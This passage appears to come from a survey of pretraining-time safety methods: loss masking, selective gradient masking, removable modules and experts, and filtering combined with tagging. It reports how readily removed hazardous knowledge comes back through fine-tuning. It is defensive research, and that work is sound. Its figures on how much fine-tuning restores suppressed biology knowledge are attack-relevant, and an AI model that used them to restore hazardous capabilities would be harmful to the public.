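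Both versions produced much less toxic text than ordinary training on the same documents. Simple classifiers also recognised toxic comments better from these models' internal activations than from those of an ordinarily trained model. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the toxic ones were evidently needed. The advantage lasted through instruction tuning on 150,000 examples. Adding more toxic text made the masked version's output somewhat more toxic, but by much less than with ordinary training.

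A second experiment used facts about invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers about them and treated the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training on the answers | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often repeated the name from the question. The masked model almost never did, although its loss did not directly penalise names. This is probably because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others, so training on words such as "she" at the start of an answer made names less likely. The models learned most of the facts but gave fewer correct answers than the model with ordinary training.

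This success is also a warning about dangerous knowledge, because a model that can't name something may still contain a good deal of information about it. Rathi and Radford's loss masking works the same way as masked SLUNG, and their loss-masked model recovered its medical knowledge much more easily than one that was never shown the medical tokens. After refusal training, the loss-masked model also refused slightly fewer health questions than an unfiltered model. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

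### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A developer can also let the model learn a dangerous subject but control where in the weights it is stored. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. They call their method Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. It splits the weights into $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, the part to delete, and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, the part to keep, and handles training text in three ways:

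- For text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but the update changes only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
- For text confidently labelled as something else, the software sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- For all other text, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently. The released model then needs no tag, because the weights that learned most about the subject are gone.

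The researchers tested this method on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared the method with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Then they fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

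| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

A tagged model would probably recover at least as quickly as the unlearned one. SGTM did as well as the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. This test shares a weakness with the one in *DETER*, because a model can catch up in predicting biology text without relearning many biological facts.

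The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues also trained a small bilingual model with 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, then deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish only as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The labelled text makes one part of the network specialise in Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly updates that part too. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

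Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found similar behaviour in larger models. They added a small module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and could remove any of them after a single training run. With modules removed, models with up to 5 billion parameters closely matched models trained on filtered data, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, which is a fairly weak attack. When only half of the training data had labels, an 800-million-parameter model without the modules predicted the removed subjects as well as a standard model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as a standard model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

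All these models had to be built this way from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Their method adds new experts, trains them to take over the hazardous knowledge, and removes them before release. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed general knowledge scores by less than 3.

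After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 44.1% to 78.3% for the best unlearning method. But Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back during post-training, where they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and then remove them again. The result therefore seems to concern fine-tuning by the original developer. Someone who fine-tunes the released model would not have those experts and might well recover more of that knowledge.

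Deleting parameters doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does. Whether the method would work for abuse is also less clear, because abuse combines ordinary words and social knowledge that the rest of the model needs.

### Filtering the worst and tagging the rest

A developer could filter out the most dangerous text and tag what is merely undesirable. This makes sense because filtering works better on specialised knowledge than on tendencies such as abuse. If someone bypassed the tag, the model would write abuse but know much less about weapons. For a broad subject, the developer could add active suppression, as in *DETER*.

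Tagging could also reduce the amount of training data lost to false alarms, which made up more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' list of biology terms flagged in a test set. A developer could delete the flagged documents that a second classifier confirmed as dangerous and tag the others, so the model would still learn from them. Any dangerous document that the second classifier missed would stay in the training data, but it would carry the undesirable tag.

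Some evidence suggests that labels still help after filtering. Gao and colleagues labelled training documents with their web addresses, which improved average performance for models trained on RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, and for models trained on a subset chosen by a quality classifier. But these gains were in capability, and the classifier was not designed to detect dangerous text.

Maini and colleagues come closest to testing the combination of filtering and tagging for safety, but in at least some of their models they appear to have tagged the most harmful text and rewritten the milder material, which is nearly the reverse. They also don't separate the tags' effect from that of the other data changes. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the combination directly. A good test would train four models on the same corpus, with filtering alone, tagging alone, both and neither. It would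 sample from each tagged model with and without the tag, and measure how much fine-tuning each of the four models needs to answer specific dangerous questions.
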